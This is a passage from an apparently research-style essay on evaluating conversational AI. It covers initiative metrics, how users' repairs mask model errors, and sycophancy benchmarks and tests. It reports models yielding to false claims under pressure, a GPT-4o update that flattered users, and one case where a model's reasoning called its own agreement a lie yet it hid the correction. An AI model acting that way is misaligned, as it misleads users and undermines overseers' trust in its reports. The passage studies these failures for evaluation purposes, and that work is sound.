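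Who writes the questions also matters. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals used an AI agent to search a clinical database. The agent asked for clarification after 24.8 per cent of the questions the professionals wrote themselves, but only 1.8 per cent of the fixed questions the researchers supplied. An evaluator using only the fixed questions would have concluded that the agent rarely asks for clarification.

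Other figures suggest that recent models take the initiative much more often. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 756,000 exchanges from January 2023 to October 2025, donated by 300 users. ChatGPT tried to steer the conversation in 43 per cent of exchanges, and users went along with it in 18 per cent. The share of conversations in which a user followed at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11 per cent before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to almost 50 per cent.

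But this study defined steering as ending a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information. "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" counts, so closing offers could account for most of the rise. The labels also came from GPT-4o, which matched the researchers' labels in 75 per cent of the cases they checked. A model could easily steer in nearly half its replies by this definition and still guess at missing information instead of asking for it.

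Recent assistants appear to end their replies with questions more often than those in WildChat did. It is less clear whether they ask more often when they need to, so an evaluator should measure this on the models and requests being studied, and include complete requests in the test. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the open model Qwen3.5-27B to ask more, it asked on 47 per cent of the vaguest requests but also on 43 per cent of the complete ones, so it was asking more without being much better at detecting missing information. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that users can feel better understood after a clarifying question even when the answer still has problems.

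### Measuring the lead without coding topics

Coding topics by hand is slow. Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2020), in *An Analysis of Mixed Initiative and Collaboration in Information-Seeking Dialogues*, proposed measures that a computer can calculate from the words, and applied them to more than 97,000 conversations. For each party, the program counts four things:

- **Question:** how many messages ask a question, according to a trained classifier.
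- **Information:** how many of the words that recur in the conversation this party used first.
- **Repetition:** how many words this party repeats after the other introduced them, plus pronouns such as "it" and "that", which usually refer back to something.
- **Flow:** repetition minus information, which is positive for a party who mostly builds on what has come before and negative for one who mostly brings in new material.

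To compare conversations of different lengths, they divide each count by the number of messages. If A is the assistant's figure and S is the figure for the person seeking help, the balance between them is

Δ = (A − S) / (A + S)

The score is −1 when only the seeker shows the measured behavior, 0 when the seeker and assistant split it evenly, and 1 when only the assistant shows it. Adding 1 to the score and dividing by 2 gives the assistant's share.

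In MultiWOZ the balance for questions was 0.32, so the human assistants asked about 66 per cent of the questions. But Shaikh and colleagues counted 1.7 times as many follow-ups from the users as from the assistants, so which side seems to lead depends on the measure. The first measure includes questions such as "which day?", which need not be follow-ups. An evaluator who reports a single figure for "initiative" should say which kind of question it includes.

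Closing offers also distort the balance of questions. In the tenant's conversation, the model asked a question in three messages and she asked one in two, which gives a balance of 0.2 in the model's favour. Without the two closing offers, the balance is −0.33 and she appears to be leading. Long messages probably inflate the information measure, since someone who writes more has more chances to introduce words and then repeat them. Posts on a technical support forum scored 1.13 on information, while no other collection exceeded 0.40.

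Vakulenko and colleagues also compared 28 versions of a chatbot with conversations between people. Human judges found the version with the most human-like profile the most interesting, and the measures also picked out versions that asked too many questions or parroted the user. The measures were less successful with two other chatbots, Meena and Mitsuku. The repetition measure matches exact words, so it would not recognise "rental agreement" as a return to the subject of the lease. They consider it good enough for comparing large collections of conversations but too crude for judging a single one.

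## How a leading user covers up a model's mistakes

A user who opens every topic may still expose every mistake the model makes. Leading the conversation hides mistakes only if the user also does something else, such as keeping to conversations the model handles well, fixing its mistakes along the way, or asking questions without being able to tell whether the answers are right. These behaviors leave different signs, so an evaluator can look for each one separately.

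### Keeping to easy conversations

Around 2020, developers usually tested "open-domain" chatbots, which were supposed to converse about anything, by telling people to chat about whatever they liked. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) examined what kinds of conversation people had in these tests. They used a list of 39 everyday kinds, such as gossip, making plans and breaking bad news, which earlier researchers had compiled from week-long diaries kept by 48 students. Two annotators used the list to label test chats with Meena, a Google chatbot, and both labelled 44 of the first 50 chats as small talk.

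Google also collected chats between pairs of people under mostly the same instructions, and 49 of the first 50 were small talk too. Strangers with nothing to do but chat will make small talk, whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot. In small talk, people expect to jump between subjects and politely overlook odd remarks, so they may excuse a chatbot that keeps losing track of the conversation.

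Doğruöz and Skantze then tested Blender, a Facebook chatbot released in 2020. Its developers had asked judges to compare chats with its best version to the human chats from the Meena evaluation, and the judges preferred Blender 49 per cent of the time. Doğruöz and Skantze had one tester hold 16 assigned kinds of conversation with Blender and with another person, and keep returning to the assignment if the other party changed the subject. Judges preferred the person in 15 of the 16 and had no overall preference in the other, persuasion. In one conversation, the tester proposed deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars. Blender called this a good idea and asked about hobbies, but a few messages later it was talking about its cat.

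The tester led all of these conversations, so a change of leader did not expose the failures. Doğruöz and Skantze attribute the result to the wider range of conversations, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Blender also lost at small talk, by 1.8 points on a scale from −3 to 3, and its average loss across all 16 kinds of conversation was 1.9. If small talk hid its failures, Blender should have done much better there. The tester's persistence may have mattered as much as the assignments, and the tester also knew which partner was the chatbot. Both chatbots are primitive by today's standards, so these scores don't show how current models would perform. The small-talk count is a more reliable finding, because it describes what people do when a test gives them no purpose.

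Letting users choose the subject does not always affect the results. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) let crowd workers choose what to discuss with ten chatbots, and about 84 per cent of the workers who passed the quality checks chose something they liked. When the researchers prescribed the subjects instead, the chatbots' overall scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match. Repeating the free-choice experiment gave 0.969, so prescribing the subject made no detectable difference to the ranking. However, the workers were still just chatting, and telling them to talk about dogs does not change what the chatbot has to do in the way that telling them to ask for a favour would.

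People with their own purposes also use models in more varied ways than people told to chat. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 24,000 conversations in which volunteers made their own requests to models that can search the web. Only 19 per cent of the requests were simple factual lookups, whereas the most widely used tests of such models consisted mainly of factual questions.

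An evaluator can find this kind of coverage gap by sorting the test conversations by type and comparing the proportions with those in logs of real use.

### Fixing the model's mistakes

In ordinary conversation, people start a repair about every 1.4 minutes, according to a survey of twelve languages cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026). In logs of chats with language models, Shaikh and colleagues found that users do much of the repair work.

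Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, show how such a repair can make a model look better. They told GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The model assumed that the violin had broken and said it was sorry, without asking which object the user meant. They then tried several versions of the user's next message. When the user mentioned being left with small pieces of glass, the model gave safety advice about the broken bottle without acknowledging that it had guessed wrong. When the user objected that "the other thing broke", the model apologised but then described someone dropping a bottle, although the user had dropped the violin.

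Anyone who read only the end of the version about broken glass would find sensible advice and miss that the user had supplied the fact the model should have asked for. Pütz and Esposito conclude that chatbots take part in repair without understanding what it is about. A few exchanges with one old model can't establish that, but an evaluator can record who supplied the missing fact without settling the question.

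Sometimes the user supplies nearly all the correct information. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, analyses a real conversation in which a user quotes some lines from a hymn and ChatGPT names the wrong hymn three times. The user types the correct title, "Babylon is Fallen", in capitals, and ChatGPT says the lines are not from that hymn. Asked for the lyrics, it produces two wrong sets. The user finally pastes in the correct lyrics, and ChatGPT confirms that they are from "Babylon is Fallen". A grader who looked only at this last reply would mark it correct.

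How much a user's challenge helps depends heavily on the model. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five models on 2,511 maths word problems that had an answer and 2,600 that had none. A model passed an unsolvable problem if it declined to give a number. The researchers then challenged every reply in three ways: they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct, and asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", having chosen 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the problems. The ranges below cover the three challenges.

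| Model | Solvable: right at first | Unsolvable: right at first | Solvable: right answers kept | Solvable: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | over 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% |

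In the first replies alone, GPT-4o and DeepSeek are 23 points apart on problems that have no answer, but only two points apart on problems that have one.

The challenges show how a user's knowledge can conceal a weakness. Suppose that a user already knows the answers and challenges DeepSeek only when it is wrong. Out of 100 solvable problems, it gets 95 right at first, and the challenges rescue three or four of the other five, so it looks almost perfect. A user who doesn't know the answers might challenge all 100 replies. DeepSeek would then abandon between 29 and 41 of its 95 correct answers. (The paper's appendix reports an even larger loss, which these rates do not explain.)

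GPT-4o has the opposite weakness. It keeps its right answers but also most of its wrong ones, so a user who spots a mistake often can't get it fixed, and the mistake stays visible. A user's repairs therefore improve the apparent performance of models that accept correction and do little for models that resist it. But a model that accepts correction may also accept a wrong suggestion. When the user suggested 36 as the answer to unsolvable problems, Claude gave that answer for 1,127 of them, while GPT-4o was no more likely to give it than before.

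These rates come from maths problems and scripted challenges, and a real user who explained what was wrong would probably get more corrections. The correction rates for the most accurate models are also rough, because those models made few mistakes. Claude's rate on solvable problems is based on about 50 wrong answers. All five models now have successors, which may behave differently.

Evaluators can detect this kind of help by scoring each task twice, once at the model's first full attempt and once at the end of the conversation. If a model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks at first and on 90 by the end, evaluators should look at what the user contributed to the 30 that improved. The user may have covered up a failure if they noticed a mistake and pointed it out, but not if they only answered a question from the model.

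Users also let many problems pass. The same 2026 review describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people started fewer repairs when they talked through a text interface, and fewer still when they knew a machine had produced the words. A smooth transcript is therefore even weaker evidence of success when one party is a chatbot.

### Asking what the user cannot check

Teachers often ask questions they already know the answer to. Erdal borrows an example from the sociologist Hugh Mehan, in which a teacher asks Denise what time it is, hears "2:30" and replies, "Very good, Denise." The teacher can judge the answer because the teacher already knows the time. Someone who wanted to know the time would have thanked Denise instead, and would have had to take her word for it.

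A user who can't check a model's answers at first may become able to during the conversation. In another of Erdal's cases, a user asks ChatGPT where ancient Greek texts mention laurels for Olympic athletes. ChatGPT quotes a passage about crowns of wild olive and gives a link. Because the link leads to a real page, the user can check the quotation, and finds a description of a temple sculpture with centaurs instead. The user then asks for the full text of that section, which is now easy to check. ChatGPT repeats and extends the false quotation, and the user leaves.

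Erdal searched for conversations in which users had noticed errors and found 24 suitable ones, so the thesis cannot show how often errors go unnoticed. An experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea. The researchers asked 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot and could then change their answers. The researchers had put the same questions to the model beforehand and arranged for it to be right on exactly three of each person's four.

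Questioning the model helped participants who knew little about the subject, raising their accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent. But they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted all of the model's original answers.

Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 still reached the right answer. In 20 of these conversations, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, the participant caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. This is evidence that a persistent user can find errors even in an unfamiliar field. But users can't find an error by catching contradictions if the model is consistently wrong.

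An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results. People working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If so, the benefit came largely from what people already knew, and it would shrink as models came to know more than their users. The lower accuracy in longer conversations could also be because people talked longer about harder questions.

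Looking things up does not fully solve this problem. In the other experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching GPT-4's answers online, and they became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that finding support for any part of an answer made people trust its conclusion.

People who cannot check an answer may judge it by features that have little to do with its accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In Search Arena, where users voted on answers to their own questions, irrelevant citations were associated with winning the vote almost as strongly as citations that supported a claim (coefficients of 0.273 and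 0.285). This is only a correlation, and it does not hold everywhere. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations.

A more accurate model's remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to maths problems were right. The students judged correctly 84 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer, and 81 per cent when they also saw the model's explanation. The difference is small, and the students could often work out the answer themselves. In a larger comparison that used language models as judges, the most accurate models' explanations tended to be among the least helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and this problem occurred mostly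 with wrong answers.

An evaluator can measure how inflated the ratings are by showing the same conversations to two groups of raters and giving only one group the correct answers. If the group without the answers gives a conversation five stars and the other group gives it two, the difference comes from not knowing the answers. Having users ask only questions they can already answer would avoid this inflation, but it would leave out most of the reasons people consult a model, and such users would be unusually good at repairing its mistakes.

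### What this does to the scores

These effects can combine. In an invented example, Model A is slightly better at direct requests, but Model B is much better at asking necessary questions and warning users about risks they haven't mentioned.

| What the conversation requires | Model A's success | Model B's success | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a direct request | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
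| Asking a necessary question | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Raising an unmentioned risk | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

A model's overall score is its success at each kind of conversation multiplied by that kind's share, added up. On the test, Model A scores

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.873

and Model B scores 0.874. With the shares found in real use, A scores 0.670 and B scores 0.818. Neither model has changed, but a gap of 0.001 has become one of 0.148.

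More testing of the same kind would not solve the problem. An evaluator would need over 800,000 test conversations with each model for a gap of 0.001 to exceed the usual 95 per cent margin of error, and would then conclude that B was trivially better. With the mix found in real use, about 65 conversations per model would be enough to detect the gap.

Something similar happens with real models. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) found that adding missing context to vague requests could change which model ranked higher. In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B, the win rate rose from 66 to 75 per cent when both the models and the judges received the context.

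Now suppose that users repair some of the failures. If *s* is the model's success without help and *r* is the chance that a failure gets repaired, success at the end of the conversation is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

If users repair half of all failures in real use, A appears to improve from 0.670 to 0.835 and B from 0.818 to 0.909, and the gap between them halves to 0.074.

The chance of repair probably differs between the two models, because it depends on the user noticing the failure and the model then fixing it. If a tester points out every failure, and A fixes 70 per cent of them while B, like GPT-4o in the maths experiment, fixes only 10 per cent, A finishes with 0.901 and B with 0.836, which reverses their ranking. A is then the better choice for users who notice every failure, but B is still ahead by 0.148 for users who notice none.

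User ratings add a further distortion. Suppose that users repair nothing and notice every failure except a missing risk warning. They would count every conversation that calls for such a warning as a success, and these conversations make up 15 per cent of real use. They would rate A as successful 79 per cent of the time, when the verified figure is 67, and B 88 per cent of the time, when the verified figure is 82. The ratings would therefore overstate success by 12 points for A, which warns people less often, and by 6 points for B.

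## Testing whether the model agrees because the user led it there

Suppose the tenant pastes her lease into the chat and writes, "One month's notice is enough, isn't it?" One model replies that moving is stressful, but that the lease unfortunately binds her until August. Another replies just as warmly that one month is plenty. People might call both models agreeable, but only the second confirms her mistake. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when doing so goes against the facts or the user's interests.

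When the user leads a conversation, it is hard to tell whether the model is being friendly or yielding to her, because her question often contains the answer she hopes for and the friendliest reply is to agree. For example, if she suggests that her lease allows one month's notice and it does, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the model relied on the lease or on her hint.

Scoring methods can also confuse sound replies with sycophantic ones. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested the scorers from ELEPHANT, an earlier sycophancy benchmark, on 50 pairs of equally warm replies to people seeking advice. One reply in each pair reached the conclusion that the evidence supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. ELEPHANT's scorer for emotional validation flagged all 50 sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Another scorer, which checks whether a reply accepts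 the user's view of the situation, separated these pairs much better, but flagged at least 70 per cent of sound replies when their style varied more.

Pulipaka and colleagues then had a model write 200 curt, unsympathetic replies. The validation scorer flagged only 2.5 per cent of them, but their own judge rated 56.5 per cent as failing to respond properly to what the person had shared. A developer who relied on the validation score alone could improve it by making the model colder. *FIGS* therefore scores manner and substance separately.

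### How a question shapes its answer

Harvey Sacks described the preference for agreement in a 1973 lecture, as did Anita Pomerantz in a 1984 study. The term refers to how people talk, not to what they privately want. People usually agree promptly and plainly, but they tend to soften disagreement and delay it with a pause, a "well" or some partial agreement. Speakers listen for these signs. In one of Sacks's examples, someone asks whether a place has a good cook, hears a pause, and suggests that the cook is nothing special, which the other person can easily confirm. The preference reverses when people criticise themselves, since agreeing with "I'm so stupid" would be rude.

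In a chat window, the wait before a reply reflects computing time, not reluctance, so users can only detect disagreement from the model's wording. If that wording is softened, they may miss the disagreement altogether. Under one rule in *FIGS*, a model fails if it opens with "the draft looks good" and buries a serious objection among minor edits.

Questions can also draw out answers that are true but one-sided. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, recorded women students each answering two sets of six questions. One set probed for extroversion, with questions such as what they would do to liven up a party. The other probed for introversion, with questions such as when they had felt left out. The researchers then had 155 male students rate a woman's personality from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extroverted) after hearing the questions, the answers, both or neither.

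Students who heard both the questions and the answers rated the women at 5.25 after the extrovert questions and 3.66 after the introvert ones. Students who heard no recording gave an average rating of 4.40. Students readily noticed that the questions were slanted when they heard them alone, but not when they also heard the answers.

In a second experiment, with 198 students, the researchers told about half of them that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl.

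| What students heard | Not told about the questions: introvert / extrovert set | Told they were random: introvert / extrovert set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.74 / 5.05 | 4.12 / 4.10 |
| Answers only | 3.63 / 4.81 | 3.87 / 4.89 |
| Questions and answers | 3.95 / 5.17 | 3.81 / 4.76 |

When students heard only the questions, telling them that the questions had been drawn at random from a fishbowl removed the effect. Without that story, they had apparently assumed that the interviewer had a reason for asking. When students also heard the answers, knowing that the questions were random made little difference.

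Swann and colleagues also reanalysed 40 interviews from an earlier study. Interviewees accepted the premise of a leading question 97 per cent of the time, and it made little difference whether they had the trait it presumed. They could do this without lying, because nearly everyone has been both shy and outgoing at some point. The researchers expected people to reject premises about rarer traits, such as cannibalism.

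If the tenant asks only about the advantages of moving out now, a model can likewise give her a list that is accurate but badly misleading. A rater who reads the transcript is much like the students who heard both questions and answers, so a warning that the user's questions were slanted may not be enough. Running the conversation again with a user who leans the other way is safer.

People also ask slanted questions without being told to. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) gave women a hypothesis about someone's personality and let them choose their interview questions. The women mostly used these questions to look for evidence in favour of the hypothesis.

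### Borrowing the user's words

Models also pick up their users' vocabulary. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations described earlier. The score is how much more likely one party is to use a word, or a type of word, when the other has just used it. For common nouns in English, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. In two collections of conversations between people, the score ranged from 0.103 to 0.132. For function words such as "the" and "of", ChatGPT scored 0.068 and its users 0.035. ChatGPT matched its users' wording more than they matched its wording in all eight languages studied.

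The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently. A reply can also reuse the user's words while disagreeing with her. For example, "Your lease doesn't allow one month's notice" repeats the tenant's nouns but contradicts her. Because shared wording can still make a reply sound as if it accepts the user's account, evaluators should judge agreement by the claims a reply makes rather than by how closely it echoes the user.

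### How far models yield over several turns

To measure yielding, *FIGS* uses a language model to simulate the user. In each of 500 scenarios, the simulated user sends five messages and adjusts its pressure based on the tested model's replies. Of these scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy and 110 for a lack of proper acknowledgement. A separate model judges the whole conversation.

Eight current models each failed between 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. About a third of these failures were severe. The most common failure was abandoning a supported position under pressure. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a test that ended there would have missed nearly all of them.

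Telling the models in a system prompt to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made them colder. Gemini's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, while its failures of acknowledgement rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. Prompting for both accuracy and warmth brought sycophancy down to 24.9 per cent without that loss of warmth, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. They wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that another model had failed, so the failure rates don't estimate how often models yield in ordinary use.

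In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) pressed models for much longer. Their simulated user is always wrong, never concedes and must make a new argument each time. It challenged models on 100 questions with a false premise and 100 advice requests that rested on a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false premise or stereotype as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed by turns 5 and 25.

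| Model | False premise: turn 5 | False premise: turn 25 | Stereotype: turn 5 | Stereotype: turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

For each model, the false-premise figures include two to eight questions on which it never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have favoured it, though a human annotator agreed with 88 per cent of the verdicts checked. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the later figures show how much pressure models can withstand rather than how often they would give way in ordinary use.

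In both studies the user leads throughout, but the failures are still visible because a separate judge scores the replies. When the user is also the judge, sycophancy can raise the score.

### What users reward

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either took their side or did not, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

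*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint, reports that people felt about 62 per cent more "in the right" when the model took their side, whereas its style had no significant effect on this. Sycophancy also raised their ratings of the reply's quality by 0.63 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.82. A warm style had smaller estimated effects, 0.25 and 0.22, which could be due to chance, though a moderate effect can't be ruled out. People in this experiment seem to have rewarded the model mainly for taking their side rather than for its warmth.

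In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Compared with those who talked to a non-sycophantic model, those who talked to a sycophantic one felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues could not check who had been at fault, but the two groups differed only in the model they used.

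OpenAI had already released a model with the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day, which took about 24 hours.

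Before release, the update's results were generally positive in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their responses with those of users on the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

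OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

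This is strong evidence that user approval can hide sycophancy, but OpenAI did not compare user-led chats with any other format.

### Four tests

An evaluator can test directly whether the user's lead changes the answer. In a paired-stance test, users with opposite views ask the same question:

1. Choose questions with known answers, and put every relevant fact in the prompt.
2. Write three versions of each question. In one the user believes the answer is yes, in another the user believes it is no, and in the third the user gives no view. Keep everything else the same.
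3. Run each version in a new conversation with memory switched off, and repeat it several times.
4. Have someone who can't see the user's view record the model's verdict.
5. Count how often the verdict follows the user. The neutral version shows which of the two users moved it.

This test also works without a known answer, because a model that sides with whoever is asking must be wrong at least once. *When the market asks no price* reports that in ELEPHANT, models affirmed both sides of moral conflicts in 48 per cent of cases.

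Another test gets the model's answer before the user expresses a view. The evaluator asks each question neutrally, keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly, and then has the user disagree. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) does this with models that handle images as well as text. It also tests a version that puts the question and the pressure in a single message. Evaluators should run both versions, because real users often reveal their opinion in the first message, before the model has answered.

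A third test varies who holds the opinion. The tenant writes either "I think one month's notice is enough" or "My flatmate thinks one month's notice is enough". If the model corrects the flatmate but agrees with the tenant, its answer depends on whose opinion it is. The evaluator should include true claims as well as false ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models by giving them evidence for the correct answer, either as a reference note or as something the user thought. The models corrected their mistakes less often when the evidence came from the user. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 53.7 per cent with the note and 40.0 per cent with the user's opinion. "I think" may have made the evidence sound less certain, but the result shows that models do not always give extra weight to what a user says.

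The last test is unfounded pushback, in which the user objects to a correct answer without offering a new fact. Ma and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask, "Are you sure?" On average, the four models abandoned between 17.1 and 73.6 per cent of their correct answers. A fixed script can underestimate the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20 per cent of the false-premise questions within five turns of scripted pressure, but on 50 per cent when the simulated user in *SPINE* adapted to its replies. The pushback should also include emotional appeals. Tang and colleagues found that these weakened the model's position in 44.3 per cent of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6 per cent for plain objections.

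### A paired example

Suppose an evaluator runs a paired-stance test on two models, using 100 yes-or-no questions about leases. Each model gets every question twice, once from a user who believes the right answer and once from a user who believes the wrong one. The results below are invented.

| Verdicts across the pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong both times | 6 | 12 |
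| Agrees with each user | 40 | 5 |
| Disagrees with each user | 4 | 3 |

Some verdicts change by chance between runs, and chance should produce about as many pairs that agree with both users as pairs that disagree with both. Subtracting the share that disagree from the share that agree therefore gives a rough measure of the user's influence, which is 40 − 4 = 36 points for Model A and 5 − 3 = 2 points for Model B.

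When the user is right, A gives the right answer 50 + 40 = 90 times and B gives it 85 times. When the user is wrong, A gives the right answer only 50 + 4 = 54 times, while B gives it 83 times. In an ordinary test in which 90 per cent of users already believe the right answer, the models would score

A: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.864

B: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.848

Model A looks slightly better than Model B, but it scores higher only when more than about 85 per cent of users already know the answer, and those users have the least need to ask. If only half the users are right, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.84.

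User ratings could make the comparison worse. If people approved of any answer that matched their own view, A would get 68 per cent approval across all 200 conversations and B only 51 per cent, even though B is right more often.

### Telling sycophancy from a justified change of mind

A model that changes its answer after an objection may have learned something. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. Its standard for what the evidence justifies is Bayes' rule, which for this purpose says

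odds that the model is wrong, after the objection = odds before × *L*

where *L* is how many times likelier the objection would be if the model were wrong than if it were right.

Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that a lease runs until August, so the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 9. If users insist equally often whether the model is right or wrong, *L* is 1 and the model should stay 90 per cent sure. If they insist three times as often when it is wrong, *L* is 3 and the odds become 3 to 9. The model should then be 75 per cent sure and keep its answer. If the user quotes a clause that lets her leave early, *L* might be 50. The odds become 50 to 9, so the model should be about 15 per cent sure of its original answer and should change it.

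In real conversations nobody knows *L* exactly. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measures that compare a model's shifts in belief with Bayesian updating and don't require a known answer. A simpler method is to run every pushback test twice, once with bare insistence and once with a relevant new fact, and to report two rates, as Ma and colleagues do:

- The yielding rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons after bare insistence.
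- The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects after receiving good evidence.

A stubborn model would have a perfect yielding rate of zero but would also fail to update on new evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, its yielding rate on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, but its updating rate fell by about 50 points. Larger models may not face the same trade-off. In *FIGS*, none of the eight models broke the rule about updating on evidence. However, a model that agreed with everything would also follow this rule whenever the evidence favoured the user. Some test conversations should therefore have the user mention a fact that damages her own case, such as a second signature on the lease she had forgotten.

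Counting changed answers alone makes justified updates look like sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues applied the scoring from SYCON Bench, an earlier test, to 55 conversations in which the user supplied valid new evidence. The scoring recorded a change of side in 25 of them, but their own judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those. The scoring also recorded no change in nine conversations where the same judge found that the model had accommodated the user without switching sides.

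A model's reasoning, where an evaluator can read it, may show whether the model's view changed. In one *SPINE* conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro had correctly explained that they detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12. In its reasoning for that turn, the model called the agreement a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the collapses that Tang and colleagues could check in this way, the correct position was still present in the reasoning in 50 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. If the correct position is absent, the reasoning does not settle whether the model agreed because the user led it there, and the evaluator has to check whether the user gave a good reason to change the answer.

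## Tests in which the model must ask the questions

To test whether a model asks for the information it needs, an evaluator can withhold the facts that decide the answer. For the tenant's request, a person or program playing the tenant would reveal that her lease runs until August only if the model asked. This format is model-led because the model chooses every question and decides when it has enough information to answer. Unlike RIFTS, which judges only the model's first reply, these tests continue until the model commits to an answer, so they also show whether its questions were good.

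Medical history-taking suits this design because medical schools already examine students in much the same way, with an actor who answers only what the student asks. Written exams describe the patient in a paragraph called a vignette, whose author has picked out most of the useful facts. To measure how much this selection helps, researchers can have a model diagnose the same cases under three conditions. In the complaint-only condition, the model gets just the patient's opening complaint. In the questioning condition, it gets the complaint and then interviews the patient. In the full-case condition, it gets every fact at once.

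If *C*, *Q* and *F* are a model's accuracy in those conditions, the share of the gap that its questions close is

(*Q* − *C*) / (*F* − *C*)

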